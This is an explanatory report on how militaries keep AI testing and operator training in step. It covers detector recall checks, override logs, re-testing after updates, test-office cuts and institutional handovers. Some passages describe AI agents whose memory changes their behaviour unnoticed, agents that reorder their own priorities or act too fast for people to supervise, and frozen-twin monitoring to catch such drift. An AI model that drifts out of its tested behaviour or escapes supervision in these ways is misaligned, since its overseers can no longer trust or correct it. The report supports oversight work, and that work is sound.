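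If the unit moves from desert to forest, the old recall figure no longer applies. Testers need new video from the forest, and until they have it, analysts should treat the detector as untested and check both its flags and the unflagged footage. If the detector finds all of the first 29 vehicles, filmed on separate occasions, it meets the unit's standard for that forest. If it misses several, the testers need more scenes, and the instructor needs clips of trees and shadows.

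A change of task may alter the procedure even if the detector performs as before. Suppose the unit used the detector to guard convoys and now wants to count traffic. A missed vehicle now matters less, but false alarms spoil the count, so the unit should reconsider the alert threshold. It also needs to tell analysts that the old threshold was set for a different purpose.

Commanders know about moves and new tasks in advance, so they can plan a re-test. Horvitz and colleagues recommend that a system's documentation include requirements for re-testing in a different scenario or setting, with definitions of both. Without a definition of "forest", for example, two officers could disagree about whether an orchard counts.

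Other changes have no clear starting date. For example, an opponent may begin to drape vehicles in netting one convoy at a time. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that the screen should warn operators when conditions differ significantly from those the developers trained the system for. Such a warning would help with snow, which changes the whole image, but might miss a net that covers a few dozen pixels. The weekly check with known vehicles could also miss it if the unit always uses its own uncovered trucks, so whoever runs that check should copy what opponents are doing now.

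### Turning a field report into a test, a lesson or a rule

Many of the most harmful failures of autonomous systems are rare, and the Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before fielding is often impossible. It recommends continued monitoring through data logs, automatic measurements and user feedback, along with regular tests in realistic scenarios and dedicated teams that try to make the system fail. It lists better training and doctrine among the benefits, but doesn't explain how findings from the logs should be incorporated into training courses. The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it would cover an autonomous drone but not a detector that only advises an analyst.

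An analyst may notice that the detector missed a truck in the dust behind a convoy. A useful report of the miss includes the clip, the software version, what the detector showed, what the analyst did and the evidence that a truck was there. A tester then runs the clip through the same software version. If the detector finds the truck this time, the fault may lie in the video link or the screen. If it misses the truck again, the tester checks whether the statement of limits already covers the failure.

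If the truck had been in dense fog, the detector's miss would have been expected, and one more example would add little to the test data. But if the analyst did not search the video by eye, the instructor should find out whether they had forgotten the rule, had failed to recognise the fog or had no time. A new lesson would help an analyst who forgot the rule or did not recognise the fog, but only more staff or fewer video feeds would help one who had no time.

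The miss in dust is new, and a single clip can't show how often it happens. The tester collects 40 dusty clips from different days and roads, and the detector finds the vehicle in 24 of them. Its true recall in dust is therefore somewhere between about 45 and 74 per cent, well below the unit's standard. Dust moves from "not tested" to "tested and fails" in the statement of limits. The instructor adds dusty clips to the lesson, and the commander extends the rule on searching by eye.

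Analysts should get interim guidance before all this is finished. On the day the report arrives, the unit can tell every shift to search dusty video by eye for now. One credible report is enough to justify a temporary precaution that takes a few minutes, but a permanent rule should be backed by a test. The notice should have an end date, or it may still be in force when no one remembers the reason for it.

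The tester should set aside some of the new clips for later tests and for the exam before sharing the rest, since neither works with clips the developer or the trainees have already used.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976 and has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. An analyst who accepted a wrong flag from an AI system would need similar protection, since few people will report a mistake that could end up in their personnel file.

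Reports can also change procedures, as they did with the FAA's briefing on the cabin-pressure horn. But even two million reports don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

### What override logs leave out

Software can record every time an analyst rejects a flag or adds a vehicle that the detector missed. Such a log takes little effort to keep and doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to write a report. It is not an exact record of the detector's errors, because it omits errors that nobody noticed and includes some overrides in which the analyst was wrong.

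Suppose analysts using version 2 work through 2,000 clips from a busy road, half of which contain a vehicle. The detector misses 60 vehicles and raises 50 false alarms:

| What happens | Number | In the override log? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst adds a vehicle that the detector missed | 30 | Yes |
| The analyst also overlooks the vehicle | 30 | No |
| The analyst dismisses a false alarm | 40 | Yes |
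| The analyst accepts a false alarm | 10 | No |
| The analyst dismisses a correct flag | 19 | Yes |

Of the log's 89 entries, only 70 are detector errors, and the other 19 are analyst errors. The log is missing another 40 detector errors, which are the ones that reached the commander.

Now suppose the analysts grow tired or complacent. They add only 10 missed vehicles and dismiss only 20 false alarms, while the other figures stay the same. The log shrinks from 89 entries to 49, although the detector has not changed and twice as many of its errors get through, 80 instead of 40. A manager who measured quality by overrides would see a large improvement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with approval rates, which rise when a system becomes more reliable but also when approval becomes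 routine. It calls for organisations to count rejections and record the reasons.

Overrides also cluster where analysts already look. If analysts search foggy video by eye, the log will fill up with misses in fog and contain few of version 3's misses on gravel. A developer who retrained the model on these entries would address the misses in fog that analysts already catch and neglect the misses on gravel that go unnoticed. The 19 mistaken dismissals would also teach the model that real vehicles were empty road.

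A random check can reveal some of the vehicles that were neither flagged nor reported. In the example, 980 clips had neither a flag nor a report from the analyst, and 30 of them contained a vehicle. If a second analyst carefully reviewed a random 200 of these clips, about 6 would contain a missed vehicle. That is enough to show that vehicles are being missed, but not in which conditions, so the unit should add extra clips from gravel, dust and any other condition it has doubts about. The second analyst may also overlook vehicles, particularly in fog, so the unit should, where possible, compare the clips with what a ground patrol or another sensor found.

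### Systems that change without an update

Version 2 of the detector stays the same until someone installs version 3, but some other systems can change while in use. The Department of Defense guidebook discusses models that continue to learn after fielding, which are not yet common. It gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Operators might barely notice the change until the vehicle had to cross brown ground. For such systems, the guidebook says, test results describe the system only as it was when tested. A model may also lose what it learned about rare but important situations if it spends most of its time in ordinary ones.

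AI agents can change even if the underlying model does not. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and may keep a memory from one session to the next. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to have agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. Richard and colleagues published their review of how to test such agents that August. From 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, they collected 240 testing practices and worked out what these take for granted. They found eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken:

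| What established tests assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It decides what to look up |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | It may gain tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | A small early difference can affect every later step |
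| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | It can reorder its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents act on one another's output in ways nobody specified |
| A person can supervise the system | It may act too fast, or change too much, for an operator to follow |

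The assumption about declared changes matters most for keeping training current. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea from one officer's watch to the next. It gives the relieving officer both sensor observations and its own inferences, and the officer can't tell them apart. These inferences were not in its memory during testing, but they now affect what it does. The software version is the same, so no one orders a re-test. Wiping or freezing the memory would restore the tested system but remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

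The same could happen to an assistant that ranks the detector's flags. After a quiet month, it might record that vehicles on one road usually belong to farmers and start putting flags from that road at the bottom of the list. Analysts who learned in March that it ranked flags by confidence would be wrong in April, and there would have been no update to alert them to the change.

One remedy that Richard and colleagues discuss is a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the model, settings and memory it had when officials approved it. Testers regularly run the twin on a sample of the cases that the working agent has handled and compare the results. Identical copies may also disagree by chance, so the testers first have to measure how often that happens. Suppose two fresh copies give different advice on 8 cases in 100, and the unit checks 100 cases each week. If the unit ordered a re-test whenever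 the working agent and its twin differed on 10 or more cases, it would do so in more than a quarter of weekly checks even if nothing had changed. With a limit of 15, it would order an unnecessary re-test about once in 75 checks.

The twin also helps detect slow changes. A monitor that compares this week with last week may classify each small change as normal, whereas the twin remains a fixed point of comparison. The twin shows only that the agent's behaviour has changed, so someone still has to decide whether the agent has adapted sensibly or gone wrong, and whether analysts need to know.

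If analysts report that the agent has acted on a false belief, someone has to correct the agent's memory as well as teach analysts about the error. Richard and colleagues note that copies of the belief may survive in summaries or in other agents' memories, and that damage can build up before a correction reaches every copy.

### Giving evidence an expiry date and an owner

Testers cannot remove all uncertainty about an agent. Richard and colleagues propose to manage what remains through "defined expiry conditions and assigned ownership". A test result would stop counting as evidence when a stated condition occurred, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Officials would have to keep renewing their approval to use the system.

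A unit might write that the test results for the assistant that ranks flags expire after 60 days, or sooner if the assistant gains a new tool, the unit moves, or the assistant differs from its twin on 15 or more cases in 100. A particular test officer would be responsible for either renewing the evidence or declaring it out of date. If the officer declares it out of date, analysts would go back to reviewing flags in the order they arrive. The unit could apply the same conditions to the lesson based on the test results, so that an instructor stops teaching findings that the testers have withdrawn.

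The proposal still lacks the most important thresholds. Richard and colleagues call it an open question how much an agent's behaviour must change before an organisation should re-test it, return it to an earlier state or withdraw it. The 60 days and 15 cases above are only examples, so a unit would have to choose its own limits with little evidence to guide it. Richard and colleagues ran no trials, and their account of how agents weaken established tests comes mainly from reasoning about how agents work. They relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews, so they may have missed classified work that already deals with some of these problems.

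The review's largest gap concerns operators. Richard and colleagues list supervisability, a person's ability to act as an effective check on the system, as one of the eight assumptions, but they did not assess how to restore it. That assessment requires experiments with people, which were outside their review. It also requires a stable measure of the agent's behavior, because judging whether operators rely on the agent appropriately depends on knowing how often it is right. They cite research suggesting that operators of changing systems must continually update their mental models and that training them once is not enough, but no one yet knows how often to retrain them or what the retraining should cover.

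### When updates arrive faster than courses

Suppose testers need 5 days to compare two versions, instructors need 5 to revise the lesson, and the unit needs 10 to teach it to every shift. If a new version arrives every 30 days and the unit installs it at once, some analysts will work with outdated training for 20 days. If a new version arrives every 14 days, some analysts will always be working with outdated training. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting frontier models leaves little time for this work.

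The simplest answer is to delay the release until the training is ready. Analysts then always use a version they know, though it is a few weeks old. Whether the delay does harm depends on the update. Suppose analysts search only foggy video by eye and recover 30 per cent of the misses there. Out of 1,000 vehicles, version 2 would leave about 50 unreported and version 3 about 52, so installing version 3 before the training would gain nothing. If the training also taught analysts to search gravel, and they found half of the 20 pale vehicles that version 3 newly misses there, version 3 would leave only about 42 unreported.

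Delaying an update is harder to justify when the old version has a dangerous fault or a security hole. Developers can release security fixes separately from changes to the model, so that a unit can install the fixes immediately and the model changes later.

A unit can also skip versions, installing every third one, for example. It then has to compare the new version with the one its analysts know, because new errors can add up across updates. If each of two consecutive updates has a compatibility of 0.95 with the version just before it, the second could have a compatibility of only about 0.90 with the version the analysts know.

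As a compromise, the unit could allow version 3 on paved roads immediately and keep version 2 for gravel until analysts have taken the short course. This works only if the screen shows analysts which version they are using. Releasing version 3 to one shift first would also limit the harm from any error the testers missed and would produce early field reports. But an analyst covering another shift might then face a version they have never seen.

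Notices within the system reach everyone at once. Horvitz and colleagues want designs to be open about updates and new capabilities, but users can easily dismiss a list of changes shown at log-in. A notice that appears when the relevant case arises should work better. If the software has a map of the area, it can remind analysts to search by eye whenever the drone is over a gravel road. The experiments with on-screen notes about woodpeckers and fake reviews suggested that a warning helps only when people can act on it, and here analysts can search the video themselves. But after a dozen updates there may be so many notices that analysts stop reading them, so the unit should remove each one when the weakness it describes is gone.

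If version 3 performs worse than expected, the unit may want to go back to version 2. This is also a change of model for operators who have learned to rely on version 3 in fog, so the unit would need to remind them of version 2's limits before their next shift. The unit should keep the version 2 lesson for as long as it keeps the version 2 software.

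## What organisations need for testing and training to support each other

An instructor can revise the lesson for a new version of the detector only after a tester sends the results. The two may share an office in a small company, but in an armed force they often belong to different commands with different deadlines, and the developer may own the data they both need. The exchange works better if someone is responsible for it, the instructor can see the results, there is time to use them, the staff understand both statistics and the operators' job, and people can safely report bad news.

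Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from audits, expert panels and organisations' accounts of themselves. None of it compares similar units with and without a given condition, so the size of each condition's effect is unknown.

### Someone who owns the handover

Testers have done their job when they deliver a report, and instructors have done theirs when every analyst has passed the course, so the finding about fog can go unused even when both succeed. The person responsible for passing on test findings is finished only when a finding has changed a lesson or a procedure, or when someone has recorded why it should not.

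For the detector, one officer keeping a short list of findings would be enough. Each entry would record the finding, the date the testers reported it, the instructor who received it, and the lesson or rule that changed. The unit could also use the list to measure how well findings are passed on. Suppose 20 findings from the past year each called for a new lesson and a new rule. If 18 reached an instructor and 15 changed a lesson but only 5 changed a procedure, the weak point would be the people who write procedures.

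American and British defence rules don't assign this job to anyone, and the guidance on AI can be hard to find. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) follows an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software, checking at each step whether official guidance told the programme office what to do. The core guidance offered little or nothing on when to retrain a model or how to handle declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each office had to work out how to apply them. This was an exercise on paper, so it can't show what real offices do.

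The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of Air Force testing, makes the fullest case for putting one person in charge of AI testing. Its committee found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change how both services test AI. It recommended appointing a "champion", a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing. In 2022 the Air Force had also made the commander of its 96th Operations Group its chief of AI test and operations. The committee welcomed this but thought the post was too weak to make the changes it wanted. May Casterline, who co-chaired the study, told Federal News Network that a single person needs responsibility and authority for testing because it involves so many parts of the department.

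The committee's main evidence was a precedent from an earlier National Academies study of experimentation, which recommended putting one person in charge. The Air Force chose a general and, before that study ended, chartered a group that reported directly to her. The committee calls this a great success but doesn't compare the result with what the Air Force would have achieved otherwise.

The National Academies also wanted testers to tell users openly about a system's measured performance, limits and possible failures, but their study did not recommend assigning anyone to turn that information into a course. A champion could appoint someone to do it, but would be too senior to check whether the analysts in one unit have been told about a limitation such as fog. The committee also found that the Pentagon lacked formal guidance on testing AI, which the manual that took effect in December 2024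 now partly provides.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 bodies, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, that have each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit yearly statements backed by auditable evidence. The ministry describes their role as strategic, and they do not test or certify systems. They could appoint someone to manage the handover between testing and training, but they do not manage it themselves.

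The ministry expects research and purchasing teams to transfer more AI-enabled systems to operational organisations. Findings can easily get lost during such a transfer because the people who know about them stay behind. The ministry reports that the organisations concerned are setting up groups to keep oversight continuous, but these groups are too new to have shown results.

### Access to the results

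Secrecy can be reasonable, because an opponent who learned that the detector misses vehicles in fog would move in fog. But an instructor without a security clearance can't build a lesson from a secret report. Testers can often keep the miss rates and camera settings in the secret report and put only the required action in the procedure, such as searching foggy video by eye. The procedure still hints at the weakness, but it reveals much less. The instructor needs to see the full report even if the class doesn't, because otherwise nobody can check that the lesson matches the evidence.

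People with clearances can also lose access. In 2025 the Pentagon's test oversight office lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The office also had less secure workspace available, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

Contracts with suppliers can cause longer delays. In an earlier GAO audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), Air Force testers said they rely on acquisition officials to obtain data and digital models through the contract. Getting these from the contractor sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. British defence organisations also told the Ministry of Defence that they urgently need more consistent contract terms.

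A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing the contract. For the detector, the contract could require the developer to provide results for each condition, the clips the detector got wrong, and notice of every new version. It should also give the unit the right to show those clips to trainees. Otherwise, the instructor would have to describe the failures in words, and analysts would get no practice in recognising them.

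### Time between the test and fielding

Suppose a test ends 30 days before units receive the detector, and the testers keep to the US Army's timetable of an early brief within 7 days and a full report within 60. Suppose also that an instructor needs 5 days to revise the lesson and 10 to teach it to every shift. If the instructor works from the brief, analysts will be ready on day 22. Waiting for the full report would delay this until day 75, so analysts would use the detector for 45 days without knowing how fog affects it.

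Many testers have not worked to such a timetable. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, testers did not usually share findings until they had signed the report. Officials from nearly half of the eight weapon programmes that the audit examined closely across the services had not asked testers for advice when planning the purchase. Navy testers said that programme managers have little incentive to involve them early, because many prefer to put off testing while they deal with other problems. Starting testing late also delays instructors. The audit covered weapons testing in general, so conditions may differ for AI.

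Waiting for a complete test can also waste time. The National Academies heard about an AI capability whose testing stalled because flight tests of the system carrying it were delayed. The committee advised doing much of the AI testing separately beforehand. Instructors could draft a lesson from those early results and correct it after the whole system is tested, since a detector that works on recorded video may do worse over a poor video link.

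### Staff who understand both statistics and the job

A statistician who has never worked a shift may report the detector's recall at each level of video compression, without realising that analysts can't see the compression level. An experienced analyst would notice that problem, but may read that the detector found 10 of 10 vehicles in snow and tell trainees that it works in snow. The statistician would know that 10 vehicles are too few to support that advice.

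According to a National Academies committee, members of the Project Maven team translated technical measures into terms that mattered to users. The committee wanted the Air Force to train some of its testers to work inside operational units. It also proposed a career path modelled on the legal profession, in which every tester takes the same core course and some then specialise in AI.

Such people were scarce. Several speakers told the committee that the Air Force had no count of its staff with AI skills, let alone of those who could test AI. The committee predicted that the Air Force could not build the workforce it needed within five years. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to measure how well people and systems work together. Without such a measure, testers are likely to send instructors scores for the software alone. Those scores leave out how often operators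 catch the software's mistakes.

Britain has the same shortage. In their statements in the UK Ministry of Defence report, all the senior officers identified the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge, and most said that the wider workforce needs basic competence in AI. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry gives no figures for how many people completed the training or how it affected their decisions. It acknowledges that some areas will need more tailored courses.

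The report gives a similarly mixed picture of assurance, by which the ministry means gathering evidence and arranging it into an argument about how far to trust a system. Some organisations have adapted the central framework to their own work, which makes it easier for project teams to use. But the ministry says turning high-level policy into practical guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task". The report draws on officers' statements about their own organisations, so their admissions of weakness are probably more reliable than their praise.

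If experts are scarce, a unit can pair a tester with an instructor for a few days. The tester watches a shift, the instructor watches a test, and they write the statement of limits together. This takes few resources, and one tester could do it with several units.

### Safety in reporting bad news

A tester who reports that analysts catch only 30 per cent of what the detector misses may delay a programme that a superior has promised to deliver. Pressure can also come after testers report a finding. British police chiefs lowered their facial recognition threshold again when forces complained about lost leads, and the request to release new Patriot software left out most of the shortcomings in training.

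The UK Ministry of Defence wants staff to be able to raise concerns "with confidence" and says it will strengthen the existing ways to do so. It also favours having responsible AI officers at working level, who would report incidents and pass on new guidance, much as safety officers do. It says early examples have worked well, but not how many incidents these officers reported or what happened next. NASA's aviation reporting scheme has a longer record, but nobody has tested whether similar protection for people who report would bring more findings about AI-enabled systems into training courses.

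A unit can measure part of the problem during a recovery test. If analysts notice 16 of 20 planted misses but file reports on only 4, three quarters of the misses they noticed go unreported. The unit can then ask them whether they were afraid, too busy or unaware that anyone wanted a report.

### Close integration or independence

Placing testers inside operational units would help with time, access and skills, but it could make bad news harder to report. The main dispute about how to organise testing is over this trade-off.

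Supporters of integration argue that AI changes too quickly for separate offices to exchange finished reports. The National Academies concluded that testing AI requires "radically deeper" technical integration of designers, testers and users than traditional testing does. Their main example was Maven, where user feedback helped the team refine the first models after they reached units. GAO makes a similar case, citing leading companies that design, test and consult users in repeated cycles. These examples suggest that integration speeds up product development, but they don't show that it prepares operators better, since neither source compared operators under integrated and separate arrangements.

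Maven also shows why others want testers to be independent. Its models had no formal performance requirements, so users accepted each one mainly because they and the Maven team agreed that it worked well enough compared with doing the job without AI. That made decisions quick, but the team was judging its own programme's product, and users who have waited months for a tool may be inclined to accept it. Independent testers have less reason to favour acceptance.

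This concern led Congress to create the Pentagon's test office in 1983. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the services were failing to test weapons adequately and Congress was not getting the information it needed. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a general who wants a weapon fielded can't order the office to soften a finding. This independence protects the finding, but a critical report can still reach the Secretary and Congress without reaching an instructor.

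In 2008 the Pentagon adopted a compromise called integrated testing. DOT&E's *Integrated Testing*, guidance from the test office, defines it as joint planning and joint test events that supply shared data for independent analysis. To test the detector, the developer and the operational testers would film the 1,000 scenes together. The developer might report that the detector found 94 per cent of vehicles and met the contract. From the same scenes, the operational testers could report that it found only 67 per cent in fog and that analysts need a second check. The instructor would receive both reports and the clips, and nobody would pay for a second set of flights.

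Sharing data can also leave the same gaps in both reports. If all the foggy scenes were filmed in dense fog, neither report will show how the detector performs in light fog. The independent testers therefore need a say in which scenes to collect, as well as some scenes of their own. The National Academies similarly proposed that red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, be an integral part of testing but independent.

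A tester working inside a unit could share its data and daily routine in the same way. The test organisation would still write the tester's performance reviews, so that the unit's commander could not punish an unwelcome result. This arrangement seems the most sensible, but that judgement rests on reasoning about incentives, since no source here compared its performance with that of full integration or full separation.

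### The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the fielding of weapons. DefenseScoop reported that the order limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

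Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cuts. Breaking Defense, citing GAO, gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians. Depending on the starting figure, the office lost between 63 and 76 per cent of its civilian posts. GAO also published a breakdown by area, which adds up to 89 posts before the cuts:

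| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Based on the figures in the table, the office went from about 3 programmes per civilian post to almost 6. If the number of programmes stayed the same, the ratio then fell to just under 4 by January 2026. Most of the restored posts were in space and cyber.

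GAO's June 2026 audit found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, who assess individual weapon programmes, said they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. This is the most direct threat to operator training, because instructors can't teach a weakness that nobody has recorded. However, the warning comes from staff who had lost colleagues, and it describes a risk rather than confirmed cases. The cuts also reduced only the oversight of operational tests, which the services still run themselves.

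Programmes on the Pentagon's fast track were already receiving little of this oversight. Only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in the 2024 budget year to oversee more of them (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Action officers told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid some testing requirements.

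Critics in Congress want Hegseth to reverse the cuts. In an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department had still not provided any analysis to justify them. They also cited GAO's finding that the office's senior civilians had put it on a "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The order eliminated those civilians' deputy director posts. A general may find it easier to ignore a weapon's failure if a junior official has to report it. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and in June 2026 the office was analysing its workload.

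By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Warren and Norcross demanded an explanation. Military instructors may still have access to the reports through internal channels. Researchers, allied forces and anyone else without that access lost a source of findings about weapons that operators use.

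### Units that test and train together

A single organisation could also test equipment, write the procedures and train the operators. The Army test command already does much of this through a branch that turns its trials into handbooks and school material. The largest new proposal is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to link operators with engineers and entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation. Each service would also create career paths for people who work with autonomous systems, which could produce staff who understand both the technology and the job.

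The command does not yet exist, and the department is asking Congress for legislation to create it. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach its initial capability by 1 October. Its approved mission is to integrate the armed forces and industry to quickly build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems. The mission statement mentions neither testing nor operator training. Fast development cycles could get test findings to operators within days, or they could produce new versions faster than anyone can test them and train people to use them.

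The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises already combine testing and training. A photo caption in *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes the April 2026 event at Fort Bragg as a joint training exercise that tests new data-sharing and AI capabilities. A combined event gives testers realistic users and gives those users early experience, but it doesn't ensure that anyone turns the results into lessons for units that did not take part.

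Noll and McConnell write mainly about a much smaller trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College. In an exercise, a group of students without an intelligence officer had to judge which of five plans an enemy was following. They wrote detailed instructions for Claude, including rules to cite its sources and to ask when information was missing, then gave it 40 scripted reports and argued with its assessments. Claude put the chance of one plan at 60 to 65 per cent and of another at 30 to 35 per cent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to bridging equipment that pointed to the less likely plan.

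In one exercise, the students wrote a procedure, tested it and practised challenging Claude's output. Noll and McConnell conclude that this improved the students' critical thinking, but Noll was one of the students and McConnell teaches at the college. They report no measure of learning and do not say which plan the enemy was following. Comparing the students with a second group that did the same exercise without Claude and took the same test at the end would have shown whether using Claude helped them learn more. The next class could also have used a count of Claude's mistakes in its training.
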